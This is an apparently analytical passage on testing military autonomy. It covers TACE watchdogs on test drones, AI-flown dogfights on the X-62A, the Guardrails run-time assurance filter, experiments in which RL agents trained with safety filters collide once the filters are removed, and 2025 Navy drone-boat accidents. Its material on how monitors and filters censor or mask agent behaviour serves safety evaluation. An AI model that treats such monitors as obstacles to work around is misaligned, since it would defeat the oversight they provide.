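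Lutz and colleagues report ten scenarios flown in the Edwards trials with the Lynx, a small hand-launched aircraft. In one of them, two Lynxes searched together for a simulated vehicle driving round a loop. One found it and alerted the other, which flew over and came too close to the first. The watchdogs broke off the tracking and sent the two aircraft to separate loiter points. Other scenarios covered a lost link, excessive bank and boundary violations.

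The test unit at Edwards conducted what it called its first autonomy flight test on 26–28 February 2019, again with a Lynx. Thuloweit (2019), in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, reported that TACE turned the aircraft around as it approached a virtual border and that the Lynx tracked a simulated vehicle without human commands. On 25 July the unit switched to a 12-foot jet that could reach about 250 knots, compared with 30 knots for the smaller aircraft. According to Casem, in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, the unit planned to let the autonomy fly the jet out of bounds so that TACE would take over and fly it to a safe point.

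Most of these trials tested the watchdog itself. The teams provoked the breaches, so the number of breaches can't be used to estimate how often they would occur in a real mission. The trials are also limited evidence of the watchdog's reliability. Even if each of the ten Edwards scenarios had been an independent success, they would show with 95% confidence only that reliability was at least 0.74, far below the 0.999 that ranges require of a flight termination system. Scheidt and colleagues' 2015 description of TACE as "guaranteed safe testing" is therefore too strong.

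### Use since 2023

In August 2023 Johns Hopkins APL announced that it was supplying TACE to Autonomy Prime, an Air Force programme for trying out companies' autonomy software quickly and cheaply. TACE had already flown at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. On 20 July an Osprey MK III, a 7-foot, 50-pound drone, made the first autonomous flight of a new testbed there. *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* (King, 2023) describes the testbed as a way for developers to flight-test their algorithms quickly.

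The engineers had designed the Osprey's autonomy to leave the permitted airspace. ExecutiveGov reported that each time it was about to do so, the watchdog disconnected it and sent the aircraft to a safe point. The Sandboxx article *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* described the same turns but credited them to the autonomy, concluding, "Its AI made the right decision." The journalist made this mistake even though the demonstration was public and the engineers had openly programmed the misbehaviour. An official who sees only a table of sorties with no boundary violations could make it more easily.

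The proving ground had hosted its first outside developer by November 2023, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Autonomy Prime*. In August 2025, companies flew alternative navigation software on the Osprey MK III (King, 2025, *Autonomy Proving Ground Advances With First Alternative Navigation Flight*). An Air Force official called it a "black-box test environment" for small businesses (DVIDS, 2025). In a black-box test, evaluators see what the software does but not its internal logic, which makes an interrupted flight harder to interpret.

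### How an intervention changes the evidence

When the watchdog takes over, the result is censored, as it is when a range destroys a missile. Nobody sees whether the autonomy would have turned back, crossed the boundary briefly or kept going.

The watchdog also has to act early enough for the aircraft to turn before the boundary. Suppose it checks once a second and turns the aircraft at a bank of 45 degrees. A small drone flying at 30 knots may travel 15 metres before the next check and another 24 metres towards the boundary during the turn. For a jet at 250 knots, the distances are about 130 metres and 1,690 metres. The director would have to set the jet's limit about 1.8 kilometres inside the real boundary, compared with 40 metres for the drone. If the jet's autonomy would have turned back a kilometre before the boundary, the watchdog would still intervene first, and testers would never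 see how the autonomy behaves in the last 1.8 kilometres.

After the breach, the aircraft moves in ways the autonomy did not command. The two Lynxes abandoned their target because the watchdog's rules required it, so a measure of how long they tracked it would partly reflect the director's choice of limits. If the director then lets the autonomy continue, it resumes from an unplanned position, with less battery power and perhaps no target in view. Its stored data also covers a period when the aircraft did not follow its commands. Software that relies on recent history may behave in ways it never would in normal use. Analysts should treat what follows as a new run with unusual initial conditions, or restart the software first.

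The watchdog may delay messages even when it never intervenes, because each one passes through extra software. The jet would travel 6.4 metres during an added delay of 50 milliseconds. This hardly matters to an aircraft searching for a truck, but it could matter in close formation or air combat. Simulated data can also arrive late. The CODE programme required updates more than 50 times a second because an aircraft acting on old data could invalidate the test. Engineers can measure such delays on the ground by running the autonomy with and without the extra equipment.

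The simulated world is harder to correct for. In the CODE design, the software adds simulated targets after the aircraft's target recognition system has processed the sensor data. This avoids having to generate realistic video in real time, but the autonomy then receives a clean report of a truck. With a real camera, the recognition system might miss the truck in shadow, lose it behind a tree or mistake a shed for it. The test can show what the autonomy does after a target is reported, but not how well it handles errors from its own sensors. For an autonomous weapon, the omitted step includes telling a target from something it must not attack.

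The false satellite positions have a similar limitation. They test whether the autonomy can manage when its position data gradually becomes less accurate. The simulation reproduces only the kinds of error its designers chose, but real jamming may cause sudden jumps or affect the autopilot too.

### Forty sorties and six interventions

An invented example shows how much an intervention can hide. A drone flies 40 sorties with a watchdog, which intervenes once on each of six sorties. The aircraft never crosses the range boundary. With *p* as the chance of a crossing on any one sortie, the calculation used earlier for flight termination systems gives

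*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the drone crosses the boundary on no more than 7.2% of sorties, but this limit applies only while the drone carries this watchdog.

Suppose the fielded drone has no watchdog. It would presumably have flown the same way on the 34 sorties without an intervention, provided that the extra equipment made no other difference. On the other six, it might have crossed anywhere from zero to six times, so the crossing rate over all 40 sorties could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. Counting all six as crossings raises the 95% upper bound to 27.5%, nearly four times the figure for the guarded drone.

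Leaving out the six sorties would give a bound of 8.4%, but this would be a mistake because a watchdog, like a missile's termination system, tends to cut off the runs that were going worst. Statisticians can often allow for censored observations if the reason for the cut-off is unrelated to the outcome, as when a medical trial ends on a planned date.

The interventions do show directly that the autonomy took the drone to the limit on 15% of sorties. A report that gives only the number of crossings omits this figure, the most informative in the test.

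### What the records can recover

Testers can narrow their estimate of boundary crossings if they record every command from the autonomy, including those the watchdog blocks, along with the aircraft's position, speed, heading and bank at the moment of intervention. Suppose that on three of the six interrupted sorties, the autonomy had ordered the drone to a waypoint a kilometre beyond the boundary. On two others, the waypoint was inside and the drone was already turning tightly enough to stay in. The records leave the outcome of the last sortie unclear. Analysts could then estimate three or four crossings rather than zero to six. That estimate could still be wrong, because the autonomy might have changed the waypoint before the drone reached it.

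The first blocked commands are the most useful, because once the watchdog takes over, the autonomy is responding to an aircraft it no longer controls. If it keeps sending commands, within seconds they may differ greatly from those it would have sent if the watchdog had not intervened.

A simulation can continue the flight from there. Engineers load the recorded state, run the same autonomy software without the watchdog, and see whether the simulated drone crosses. They should repeat this with slightly different winds and sensor readings, since one run could be misleading. They can also simulate the 34 uninterrupted sorties and compare the results with the real flights. In the CODE trials, onboard equipment recorded incoming command messages, waypoints and the aircraft's state, while ground equipment recorded each drone's position relative to the simulated jammers. Such records would let analysts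 check what the autonomy was responding to as well as what it did.

Bill D'Amico, one of the three people who proposed TACE, recommends repeating the interrupted sequence as well. In an interview by Barton (2025), in *Testing Without Being a Tester*, he says testers should ask whether the algorithm failed, how accurate its picture of the world was, and whether the override worked. Repetition can show whether the autonomy approaches the limit the same way each time, but the watchdog will stop it at the same point, so repetition can't show what would happen beyond it.

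### The developers' case for the watchdog

D'Amico accepts that having a test director override the autonomy by hand might be enough for two slow drones on a simple mission. But he calls automatic protection "an absolute necessity" for more complex tests, for example when the aircraft are out of sight, many of them are moving fast or the test link fails. Jeff Jessen, the chief engineer of the Edwards test unit, similarly told Casem that TACE was "fundamental" to testing air combat manoeuvres safely. The unit's handbook, *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), recommends both run-time assurance, meaning such a trusted monitor and backup controller, and live-virtual-constructive methods for testing autonomy in flight.

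These people built TACE or ran tests with it, so they had an interest in its success, but their argument is convincing for unfamiliar software. Without a watchdog, a range is unlikely to let a company's untried algorithm fly a fast aircraft near other aircraft. The developers would probably have to use simulation alone, or fly in a large empty area with a pilot ready to take over. Like the watchdog, the pilot would have to stop the aircraft before it reached the boundary, and a destruct command would stop it there by destroying it. Testers who use the watchdog therefore miss little that they would otherwise have seen, and they keep an aircraft they can fly again.

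Lutz and colleagues suggest that systems like TACE could also protect autonomous aircraft in service. If the fielded aircraft kept the watchdog used in testing, the test results would apply to it much more directly. This would work for limits that make sense in combat, such as a maximum bank angle or a minimum distance from friendly aircraft. But most missions have no equivalent to the edge of a test range, so the fielded aircraft would usually fly without that limit.

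## The AI-flown F-16 and the armed drones that follow it

TACE takes control from an aircraft's software when the aircraft reaches a limit. In a dogfight, that might end every run early, so engineers have also developed filters that change a dangerous command just enough to make it safe and leave the software in control. The US Air Force has tried both AI agents and filters on the X-62A, an F-16 that machine-learning software can fly. A filter interrupts fewer flights, but testers then see the combined behaviour of the software and the filter. If engineers also trained the software with the filter, the filter may have affected what the software learned, and removing the filter could expose behaviour that no test has shown.

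### The X-62A and its protections

The X-62A, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulation Test Aircraft), belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and they can take commands from a neural network instead of a pilot. Developers often train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator, good results produce a numerical reward, and the network is adjusted to increase that reward. Engineers call the trained software an agent.

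Engineers can't check a neural network line by line like an ordinary program, and testing alone would take too long. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They plan the protections for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. The X-62A, one of two candidate aircraft, would have four layers:

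- A safety pilot on board can take control at any time.
- The experiment may use only part of the F-16's flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly), which leaves the pilot room to recover.
- Automatic safety trips switch off the experimental controller and restore normal F-16 handling if it breaks a preset limit.
- A run-time assurance filter checks each command from the network and changes it if it would lead to a collision or across a boundary.

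The first three come with the aircraft, and the test would try out the filter. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips let its team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

Run-time assurance pairs a function that engineers can't verify with a monitor, so the function does not have to be safe by itself. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that designers can develop a simple monitor to the strictest standard and the complex function it checks to a less strict one. They warn that simple checks may not be enough for machine learning, and that a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify.

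Each layer affects the evidence differently. A pilot takeover or a safety trip censors the run, as a watchdog does. The reduced envelope hides what the agent would do at the edges of the aircraft's performance, where a pilot in a close fight may need to fly. The filter lets the run continue but changes the agent's commands.

An earlier Test Pilot School project, Have Raider, avoided this last problem. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for preventing a collision. This arrangement leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged until the pilot steps in, but it depends on the pilot reacting in time. It therefore suits a gentle formation exercise better than a dogfight.

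### The dogfights of 2023

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme first flew AI agents on the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported in February 2023 that the flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations. Later that year, agents fought a crewed F-16 within visual range. According to *ACE*, DARPA's web page for the programme, this was the first such fight in the air.

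The X-62A made 21 test flights up to September 2023, according to Defense News (2024). Two pilots sat in the cockpit, monitored the aircraft's systems and switched between AI agents to compare them. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agents had to follow rules, including one on keeping clear avenues of fire. Officials declined to say how often the agents won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the purpose was to show that his team could "safely test these AI agents in a safety-critical air combat environment".

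Edwards Air Force Base states that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News reports that they never had to take over flying, which would also rule out an automatic shutoff of the agent that left them to fly the aircraft. Neither statement would rule out corrections by a filter, because the agent keeps flying while a filter changes its commands.

The calculation used earlier for flight termination systems, applied to 21 flights without a takeover, shows with 95% confidence that pilots would have to take over on no more than 13% of similar flights. This assumes that the flights were independent and the agents equally safe. The team was comparing different agents, so the figure does not describe any one of them.

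The agents also received information that they would not have in combat. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A's agent received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working it out from sensor data. He adds that the aircraft did not face uncooperative opponents or a contested environment. Like the beacon in the missile defence tests, the direct feed let the programme test one part of the system before the others were ready. In the dogfights, that part was how the agents manoeuvred against an opponent whose position they knew.

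### What has flown since

DARPA continued the combat trials in 2024. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran a test called HAVE HEAT, in which an agent used live data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company made both the pod and the system that generated the agents. It gives this total without the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. An intercept in these flights meant reaching a tactical position against the T-38, and the company does not claim that the agent chose the target or decided to shoot.

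HAVE HEAT still filled one of the gaps from 2023, because real sensor data influenced what the agent did. But a single known jet in the sky over Edwards is an easy case for an infrared sensor, so the flights provide little evidence of how an agent would handle decoys or several aircraft.

A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside developer's agent on the X-62A and tried enhanced safety rules that stop the aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. In EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school lists the two achievements together but does not say that the agent flew under the enhanced rules.

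In July 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that flights had begun with other F-16s modified so that agents can fly them. According to Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*, DARPA announced that an agent had begun controlling one of them in flight from Eglin. The Air Force's programme for these aircraft, VENOM, uses F-16s in their operational configuration. Search writes that it intends to build the agent's picture of the world from the aircraft's own sensors. That makes these F-16s closer to production-representative than the X-62A, a one-off research aircraft.

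### How a filter changes a command

Many run-time assurance filters use a control barrier function, which turns a boundary into a limit on what the aircraft may do at each moment. Engineers begin with a safety margin *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the aircraft, such as its position and speed. The margin is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then requires that

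d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, the margin *h* is large and can shrink quickly. Close to the boundary it can shrink only slowly, and at the boundary it cannot shrink at all. If the condition always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero.

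At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command nearest to the one the controller requested. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, write this as choosing the command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*(requested)‖²

while still meeting the condition on *h*. A safe request goes through unchanged, because nothing is nearer to a request than the request itself.

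In the simplest case, an aircraft flies straight at a boundary and the controller commands its speed. The margin is the distance *d* to the boundary, which shrinks at the closing speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*d*. With α = 0.1 per second and 1,000 metres to go, the aircraft may close at no more than 100 metres per second. If the controller commands 150, the filter reduces the command to 100, and the recorded speed is 100.

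Suppose the controller keeps commanding 150 metres per second. Without the filter, the aircraft would cross the boundary at that speed after 6.7 seconds. With the filter, it is still 513 metres away at that moment and closing at 51 metres per second. The filter did all the slowing, but a record of the aircraft's motion alone would look as if a cautious controller had slowed it smoothly as it neared the boundary.

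The number of corrections also depends on α. With α = 0.2, the cap at 1,000 metres is 200 metres per second, so the filter would not change the request for 150 until the aircraft was 750 metres away. Two test teams could fly the same agent and report different numbers of corrections only because they set α differently.

A pilot or agent can't command an aircraft's speed directly. Suppose the command is instead an acceleration *a* towards the boundary. Molnar and colleagues handle such cases by applying the rule twice. They define a second margin, which here is α*d* − *v*, and require it to meet the same condition. That gives

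*a* ≤ α²*d* − 2α*v*

At 1,000 metres and a closing speed of 50 metres per second, the right side is zero, so the filter blocks any further acceleration. The simpler version allowed twice that speed. At 100 metres per second, the filter requires braking at 10 metres per second squared, about 1 g. A fighter would normally turn instead, so the full method has to coordinate rolling, pitching and acceleration.

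Molnar and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and their formula assumes that the aircraft can carry out whatever the filter commands. They note that capping the commands at what the aircraft can do would lose the formal guarantee.

### The Guardrails flights

In September 2024 the X-62A flew with Guardrails, a filter based on control barrier functions. Its developers believe it was the first such filter to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Over five flights, Guardrails completed 14 test points, which are planned trials of particular limits. A human pilot supplied all the commands.

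Guardrails does not look for the nearest permitted command. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately, and takes the smallest safety margin along that predicted path as *h*. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

*u* = (1 − λ) *u*(pilot) + λ *u*(turn), where λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here β sets how sharply the system takes over. Far from every limit, λ is nearly 0 and the pilot flies normally, while at the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the turn command. This method needs less computing than the standard one and lets the pilot keep some control near a limit.

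The team told the pilot to try to break the limits. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to fly above and below that range. In another, the pilot flew at a geofence (a boundary in the air) and kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds after Guardrails had turned the aircraft parallel to it. Later tests combined the two limits and added a cap of 4 g. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the altitude limits and the geofence.

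The aircraft exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the commanded g and relied on a simplified model of the aircraft's response. The team still counted every test point as a success, so its 100% success rate includes test points with small breaches. The aircraft also bobbed mildly when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control alternated between the pilot and the backup.

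Fourteen successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that reliability is at least 0.81, even if the test points were independent trials of the same thing. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that turns such research into products. But the paper openly reports the breaches and the bobbing, and its graphs show the g that the pilot requested, that Guardrails commanded and that the sensors measured.

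Separate records of this kind are essential for judging whoever is giving the commands. From the flown command, analysts could work backwards to the pilot's request:

*u*(pilot) = (*u* − λ *u*(turn)) ÷ (1 − λ)

The request can't be reconstructed when λ reaches 1, because it then has no effect on the flight. When λ is close to 1, as it was along the geofence, a small measurement error causes a large error in the estimated request. The request is hardest to reconstruct when the pilot or agent is behaving most dangerously, so the aircraft has to record it directly.

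Singletary and colleagues intend Guardrails for AI operators as well as human ones. The flights are reasonable evidence that it can restrain bad commands from any source, if those commands resemble the pilot's. But a pilot feels the aircraft resisting and understands why. An agent may react to the changed motion with commands that no pilot would give, which could make the bobbing worse or avoid it. The flights also could not show how an agent would behave after training with such a filter, because the pilot had learned to fly without one.

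### Whether an agent comes to depend on its filter

Suppose developers train an agent in the one-dimensional example with the filter on. At 1,000 metres, requests for 100, 150 and 300 metres per second all produce a speed of 100 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to choose the safe request. Training also never includes a crossing, so the agent can't learn how to recover when it gets too close. If the developers then remove the filter, the agent may request 300 metres per second and move at that speed.

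Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues looked for this effect in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) by training 880 agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained agents with several kinds of filter and with none, then tested each finished agent 100 times with its filter on and off. In some versions, the agent lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened.

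The table shows the share of successful runs in some of Hamilton and colleagues' results for one training algorithm and one type of filter. The filter switched to a backup controller when a simulation predicted trouble.

| Task | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking, two dimensions | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
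| Docking, three dimensions | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. The penalty made this less likely but did not prevent it. Filters that used a precomputed safe region and switched to the backup only at the last moment led to less dependence than filters that adjusted commands earlier. The agents that performed well most consistently had trained without a filter and lost reward for unsafe behaviour. Training without a filter is an option in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

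They also argue that chance decides which agents become dependent, because the results varied more in the affected groups. The success figures can't establish this, because any yes-or-no result that averages 0.34 has a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is the value they report. The standard deviation would be the same whether a third of the agents always succeed or every agent succeeds a third of the time.

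The effect was much larger in a later experiment. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes training simulated robots to cross a space with obstacles without hitting anything. In the hardest setting, which had three robots and four obstacles, robots trained by a standard algorithm with the safety filter on had collisions in 98.3% of runs once the filter was off. All the robots still reached their goals, so the collisions would not have shown up in a test that scored only arrivals.

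*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) supports the same warning about scores. It reports robot experiments in which task success was about 80% with the filter on or off, but every unfiltered run broke a safety limit. Testers who want to know whether an agent needs its filter have to measure safety separately from task success.

Developers can reduce this dependence on the filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained the robots on the commands that the filter let through, rather than on the robots' own requests, the share of runs with collisions fell to 8.0%. It fell to zero when they also trained the robots to copy the filter's responses in invented near-collisions, but rose to 7.0% with 16 robots, far more than in training. Small real drones using the method completed 17 of 18 flights without contact and without a filter. Removing the filter was safest in situations like those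 in training, and a weapon's developers can't count on combat to resemble its training.

Other researchers see no harm in an agent depending on its safety filter if the filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can converge on the best behaviour the safety limits allow if it trains with an ideal filter, one that prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), agents learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless corrections, and they must keep the same filter when deployed. Both results concern agents that keep their filters, so they don't contradict Gadipudi and colleagues' findings about collisions.

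None of these experiments involved a fighter aircraft, and the effect of removing the filter ranged from none to almost certain collision, so the results can't be used to predict how a particular combat agent would behave. They do show that a clean record with the filter on is no evidence that the agent is safe with it off. A filter used in training can also cause the fault that it later hides, whereas the practice head on a torpedo could hide a fault but did not cause one.

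Testers can check for this before a flight by running the same agent in a simulator with each filter on and then off, from the same starting points. In flight, they can record how far each command sent to the aircraft differs from what the agent requested. If the corrections are frequent or large, the filter determines much of how the aircraft flies, and results from those flights should not be used as evidence of how an aircraft without it would perform.

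### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force plans to use agents in collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Search puts the planned number at more than a thousand. In August 2026 the service was close to a possible decision to narrow the field for the second group, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*.

Evidence from the X-62A will apply only in part to the armed drones, because they won't carry a safety pilot. On the X-62A, a safety trip restores normal F-16 handling and the pilot keeps flying. An uncrewed jet would need a backup controller that could bring it home or hold it somewhere safe, and engineers would have to test that controller too. The Air Force is also unlikely to keep the reduced flight envelope unchanged, because doing so would give up performance it paid for.

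A filter is easier to keep, but its range boundary would have to be removed, as TACE's would, and other limits might change too. The 4 g cap in the Guardrails flights, for example, protected a pilot. An uncrewed jet could turn harder, up to its structural limit, and tests under the 4 g cap would not have shown how the agent behaves in those harder turns.

How weapons are released matters just as much. If a person must approve each attack, the aircraft does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, and a realistic test must include that person, with the delays and distractions of a fight and a radio link the enemy may be jamming. If the fielded aircraft can attack without approval but a range officer must consent to each test shot, the test will not show the attacks the officer refuses, which the aircraft would have carried out in combat. Recording every request to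 fire, including refused ones, would recover some of that information.

Any filter that stays will have to work with combat sensors. Search notes that an aircraft without satellite navigation may fall back on inertial sensors whose position error grows by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At 0.8, the error reaches about 740 metres after half an hour. Suppose the aircraft in the earlier example is really 1,000 metres from the boundary but its navigation system puts it at 1,740. The filter would then permit a closing speed of 174 metres per second and pass the request for 150 unchanged, though it would have stopped the same request on a range with good satellite signals.

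## Drone boats whose safeguards failed or caused trouble in Navy trials

Unlike an F-16, an uncrewed boat can stop and wait for help, so engineers can make it idle its engine when something goes wrong. But in three US Navy trials off California in 2025, stopped boats or failed safeguards caused trouble. In May, more than a dozen boats stopped automatically and became a hazard to other vessels. On 23 June, a boat that should have stayed inactive under tow capsized the boat towing it. In July, a drone boat ran into another that had stalled.

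BlackSea Technologies builds one of the boats involved, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). It carries up to 1,000 pounds and has a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Its rival Saronic builds the larger Corsair. The autonomy software may come from a different company than the boat, and the 2025 trials included software from Anduril and L3Harris. The Pentagon was in a hurry because its Replicator programme, begun in 2023, was meant to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025.

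### May: more than a dozen boats stop

The Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship. According to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), more than a dozen rejected their inputs and "automatically idled as a fail-safe". Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account at length. A shortened version in another blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, wrongly suggests that all 30 boats stopped.

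The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. In a routine follow-up report seen by the Journal, four sailors complained of safety violations and said Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy told the Journal it had handled the exercise safely.

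Anduril gives a milder account in its published reply, which Chomsky summarises in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company says that crews had to tow "several" boats to shore because of a software fault, and that the fault was fixed before testing resumed. It also argues that large exercises are the right place for such faults to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

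The sailors' warning and Anduril's reply could both be right, because the sailors were describing the danger if nobody corrected the software. But Anduril's argument about exercises is not a response to the complaint that its representatives had misguided the military. Even a test that is good for finding faults can put people at risk if the crews misunderstand what the boats will do.

The idle function was probably part of the product. The boats stopped automatically, without an order from a range officer, so a fielded boat with the same software would presumably stop too. The function seems to have worked as designed on each boat, since a boat that can't use its inputs is usually safer stationary than at 22 knots. The hazard came from having so many stationary boats in the same exercise.

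### 23 June: a boat under tow

The second accident happened at 3:28 p.m. in Channel Islands Harbor. *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the Pentagon's adoption of AI, gives the fullest account, and Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. Crewed support boats were towing GARCs out to sea with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. The plan was to enable the autonomy only when the GARCs were far enough out.

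One GARC, running L3Harris's software, was under tow when it lurched forward. Its autonomous mode had come on, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object. Still attached to the towboat, it sped up and slowed down, then swung from side to side in front of the boat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. His boat capsized and threw him into the water, and the drone turned back towards the boat at speed. A second captain put his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked the man up three minutes after the drone first moved.

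The 80-metre rule helps explain the lurch. A harbour tow line is normally much shorter than 80 metres, so the drone could not follow the rule without breaking the line or dragging the towboat along. There were also other boats nearby. At sea, the rule would help prevent collisions, but under tow it could make the drone pull away from the towboat. The rule doesn't explain why the drone then turned back, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

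A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. Disabling the lock should not have been enough to start the drone, because the mode also had to be switched on. Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on".

The Navy's public statement was less specific. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation indicated that "an inadvertent command" had turned on the engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, and declined to confirm the boat was a GARC. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and said it was adding procedures. The captain declined medical attention.

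L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company. That affects who is to blame, but it does not explain why one mistaken message could defeat the lock. Reuters reported in August 2025 that both this accident and the July collision resulted from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Reuters attributed this explanation to one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter.

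Two of the three safeguards were part of the test arrangements. The first, keeping the autonomy off until the boats were well out to sea, failed because a remote message could undo the lock. The second, the crewed escort, put the captain within reach of the drone but also provided the two boats that helped him. The third, the 80-metre rule, was part of the autonomy software, so it probably belonged to the product. It seems to have worked much as written, but in a situation where nobody had meant it to apply.

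### July: a collision with a stalled boat

In the July trial, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which two sources verified, and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) interpreted the footage as showing a GARC striking a drifting Corsair and apparently continuing on its course.

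The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment to Reuters. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million after the collision. L3Harris declined to comment on the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its software. The pause is weak evidence about what caused the collision, because L3Harris's software controlled only some of the vessels and Reuters did not say whether the GARC that struck the Corsair was one of them.

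It is also unclear whether the Corsair stopped because of an automatic safeguard or broke down. The people running the test knew it had stopped, but another boat was still moving fast nearby. If the GARC had a collision avoidance function, it was either off or did not work. If a person was steering the GARC by remote control, which it also allows, that person did not avoid the Corsair. The most basic safeguard would have been a procedure to keep every moving boat well clear until the stalled one was running again or under tow, but either the test plan did not include that procedure or the procedure failed.

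### Why stopping can be unsafe in a group

A boat that idles alone in open water endangers very little. In a group, the boats behind it have to react. Suppose a GARC is following another at 22 knots, 80 metres behind. If the leading boat stops dead, the follower reaches it in

80 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 7 seconds

which may be enough for software that detects the stopped boat at once, but not for an operator who first has to work out what has happened.

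Many stopped boats can also block the way for others. A boat that must stay 80 metres from everything needs a gap of at least 160 metres to pass between two stationary boats. If it can't find one, it may have to stop as well and become another obstacle. No account says this happened in May, but a test with one boat could never reveal it.

The May stops were also very unlikely to be separate breakdowns. If each boat independently had a one-in-twenty chance of idling, the chance that at least 13 of 30 would idle in one exercise would be less than one in a billion (about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). A shared fault is far more plausible, and Anduril described a single software fault in its reply. When all 30 boats run the same software, their results are not independent. If a fault in the configuration affects every boat in similar circumstances, the exercise is closer to a single trial of that configuration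 than to 30 trials.

Stopping also shifts some of the risk to the people who have to bring the boats back, as crews did overnight in May. The June accident shows that a drone can endanger the boat towing it if its autonomous control turns on. A safety assessment that ends when the drone stops leaves out the recovery, which may be the first time anyone gets close to it.

Drone boats could turn out of the formation before idling, much as the watchdogs at Edwards sent the two Lynx aircraft to separate points. Each boat would need enough reliable position data to choose a clear direction, but the fault that triggered the stop might have removed that data.

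### Changes by 2026

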